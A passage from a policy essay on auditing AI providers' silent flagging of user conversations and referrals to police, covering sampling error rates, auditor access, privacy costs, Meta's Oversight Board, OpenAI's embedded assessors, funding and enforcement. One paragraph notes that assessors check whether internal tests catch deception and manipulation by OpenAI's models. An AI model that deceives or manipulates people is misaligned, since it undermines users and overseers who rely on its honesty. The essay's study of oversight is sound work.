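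Suppose a provider made 200,000 silent flags last year that its own process left standing. Auditors re-examine 600 of them, chosen at random, and find that 60 were wrong. The error rate is 60/600, or 10%, and the usual formula gives the margin for a 95% level of confidence:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 600) ≈ 0.024

The true rate is therefore probably between 7.6% and 12.4%, so the provider wrongly flagged between 15,200 and 24,800 conversations. None of those users had complained, because none knew they had been flagged. With a sample of only 60, the margin would be about 7.6 points, too wide to be much use. Quadrupling the sample from 600 to 2,400 would halve the margin to 1.2 points.

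The sample corrects only 60 flags directly, but it can also show which kinds of conversation are most often flagged by mistake. Suppose 150 of the 600 sampled conversations were fiction, and 45 of them were wrongly flagged, compared with 15 of the other 450. The error rate would be 30% for fiction and about 3% for everything else. By rereading all its fiction flags, a quarter of the total, the provider could find about three-quarters of its mistakes. This review would include the novelist's record even if the auditors never sampled it.

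Auditors should sample rare measures separately. If 800 of the 200,000 flags led to referrals, a random sample of 600 flags would include only two or three that did. Because referrals are so few and do the most damage, auditors should read every one.

The margin accounts for chance in which conversations were sampled, but not for disagreement about what counts as wrong, which may be larger, as with the annotators in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*. Two auditors should therefore read each conversation separately and publish how often they differed. If they agreed that 60 flags were wrong and disagreed about another 40, the error rate would be between 10% and almost 17%, before adding the margin.

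An audit of flags also can't show how many dangerous conversations the detector missed. For that, someone would have to read unflagged conversations, which is a much greater intrusion.

### What auditors must see, and what it costs in privacy

For each flag in the sample, auditors need the flagged text and enough of the conversation around it to understand it. They also need the classifier's version, score and threshold, the reviewer's decision and reasons, and a record of what the provider did next. For a referral, they need exactly what the police received. The provider's own summary would not be enough, because it might contain the same mistake the auditors are looking for.

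The auditors must also draw the sample themselves, from a complete log that the provider can't alter. If the provider picks the 600, the calculation above is invalid.

Google stores Gemini API abuse-monitoring data for 55 days, so a sample drawn at the end of a quarter would miss flags from about the quarter's first five weeks. Drawing a few flags every week would avoid this without longer storage.

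All this means more strangers read private conversations, including those of people who did nothing wrong. In the example, a flagged user has a 0.3% chance of being in the sample. Auditors can work on the provider's premises, where they see no names or account details and cannot copy text. Removing too much would defeat the purpose, though, because an auditor who couldn't see the publisher's name and the chapter title might well make the same mistake as the classifier.

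A language model could do some of the reading, so no employee would have to see most of the text. The same survey describes models that look through past decisions for signs of bias. But a cautious model might wrongly confirm the flags it was supposed to check, so people would still need to read part of the sample to find out how far to trust it.

Whether this exchange is fair depends on the kind of flag. It seems easy to defend having two more people read a chat that may have led to a police visit to someone's home. That is harder to defend when a reviewer dismissed the flag in a minute, so auditors could take a smaller sample of those flags and mostly check that the provider had deleted the records.

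### Proposals that leave users out

Most published proposals focus on the company or the state and give the flagged person little to do. Cheon and colleagues come closest to proposing a remedy for the user. They also want the police to use legal process to get anything beyond the first excerpts, which would give a judge a chance to look before the police received the whole conversation.

De Mello Barreto suggests that a monitoring law could cover only signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons, and require companies to delete data after set periods. Independent boards would check that the monitoring didn't spread to other subjects, and users could sue if somebody improperly accessed or shared their data. The boards could act without waiting for a user to complain. The right to sue would help fewer people, because the proposal doesn't require anyone to tell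 users that their data had been accessed.

Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, finds that the criteria, volumes and error rates of police referrals are almost entirely hidden from the public. Christakis favours refining existing law over replacing it, and would combine better policies with technical designs that prevent the provider from reading conversations. Meta launched a WhatsApp mode like this for chats with its AI in May 2026. A provider that can't read the courthouse chapter can't easily flag it, store it or send it to the police, so the novelist would have nothing to contest. But the provider also can't step in when the plan is real, as Christakis acknowledges. People who support referrals after Tumbler Ridge are unlikely to accept such designs for every conversation.

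### Could Meta's Oversight Board do it?

There is some evidence that outside review leads companies to notify more users. Meta created the Oversight Board to review its most difficult content decisions. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the company followed the Board's guidance on telling users when it removes posts after formal government reports. Over a year, notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. These are Meta's own figures, and they concern removals that users could often have noticed anyway.

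In June 2026, the Board decided its first case about a permanently disabled account. It upheld the ban because the user had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face, but it criticised how Meta handles bans in general. It called on Meta to give users detailed reasons, including whether automation or a government request played a part, and to let them explain themselves in writing when they appeal. More than 750 people sent comments, and many complained that they had never received an explanation or couldn't appeal.

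None of those people could bring their own case, because the Board's rules don't let it take users' complaints about lost accounts. This case reached the Board only because Meta referred it. The Board would need a new power to review silent flags, since it can't open files that neither the user nor the company has brought to it.

It would also need AI companies to take part. No other company had publicly shown interest by July 2026, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, although Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* quotes the Board's co-chair describing "really preliminary" conversations. Meta had so far declined to let the Board work for others, according to a report relayed in GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*.

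### Could OpenAI's embedded assessors do it?

Unlike the Oversight Board, the embedded assessors work inside an AI company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They work in a secure on-site environment, under protocols that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. An auditor of flags that users never learn about would need much the same arrangements.

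They currently study how models behave, not how OpenAI treats users. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, describes six weeks of checking whether the company's internal tests catch deception and manipulation by its models. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also doesn't include user flags among the three areas it suggests starting with. Its advice on method would still work well for user flags, since it recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating problems.

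The weak point is the assessors' limited access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Talking to employees could matter a good deal in an audit of flags, because a reviewer might mention that the team approves nearly everything the classifier sends it, which assessors couldn't learn from any log.

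Control over publication matters too. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company also wants time to fix problems before the findings are published. A short delay is reasonable if a report would reveal a weakness in a detector, but not for an error rate, which a provider shouldn't be able to approve or block.

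### Who would pay, appoint and enforce

Providers do the monitoring, so they should pay the reviewers, but not in a way that lets them punish an unwelcome finding. Meta's funding of its Oversight Board is a useful start. Meta pays into an irrevocable trust, and in May 2026 it extended the funding through 2028, as Carozza announced in *META REAFFIRMS COMMITMENT TO OVERSIGHT BOARD WITH ADDITIONAL FUNDING*. Meta can't take back what it has paid, but it can decide not to pay again. It is the trust's only contributor, which Just Security describes as a vulnerability. A levy on every large provider, based on its number of users, would make the reviewers less dependent on any one provider.

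Auditing flags and reviewing referrals needn't be expensive. Four audits a year, each covering 600 flags, would take 1,600 hours, or about one full-time job, if two people each spent twenty minutes on every flag. Even with the two reviewers for referrals, some engineers and a secure room, the total would be far less than the cost of the Oversight Board, to which Meta committed at least $30 million a year in 2024, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026).

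A regulator or an independent panel should appoint the reviewers, because a provider could avoid choosing anyone likely to challenge it. Each reviewer should serve a single fixed term, so that hopes of reappointment don't influence their decisions. Reviewers need access to a technical team as well as lawyers, and they should be banned from working for the provider for some time after their term ends.

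Voluntary schemes are weakest on enforcement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI let assessors in voluntarily, but points out that the programme falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. OpenAI scaled back that promise within two months, and a company can also withdraw such a promise after a bad audit.

In Europe, data protection authorities can already demand access to a company's files and order it to correct or erase data, so they could enforce a reviewer's decisions without a new body. The United States has no equivalent for most users. As the nearest substitute, a provider could publicly promise to notify people by a fixed date and to follow the reviewer's decisions. Such a promise would be clear enough for users or the Federal Trade Commission to enforce. Congress or a state would have to pass a law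 to require the same of companies that promise nothing. That law would also have to bind the police, because a company can't make them ask for a postponement or put a correction in their files.
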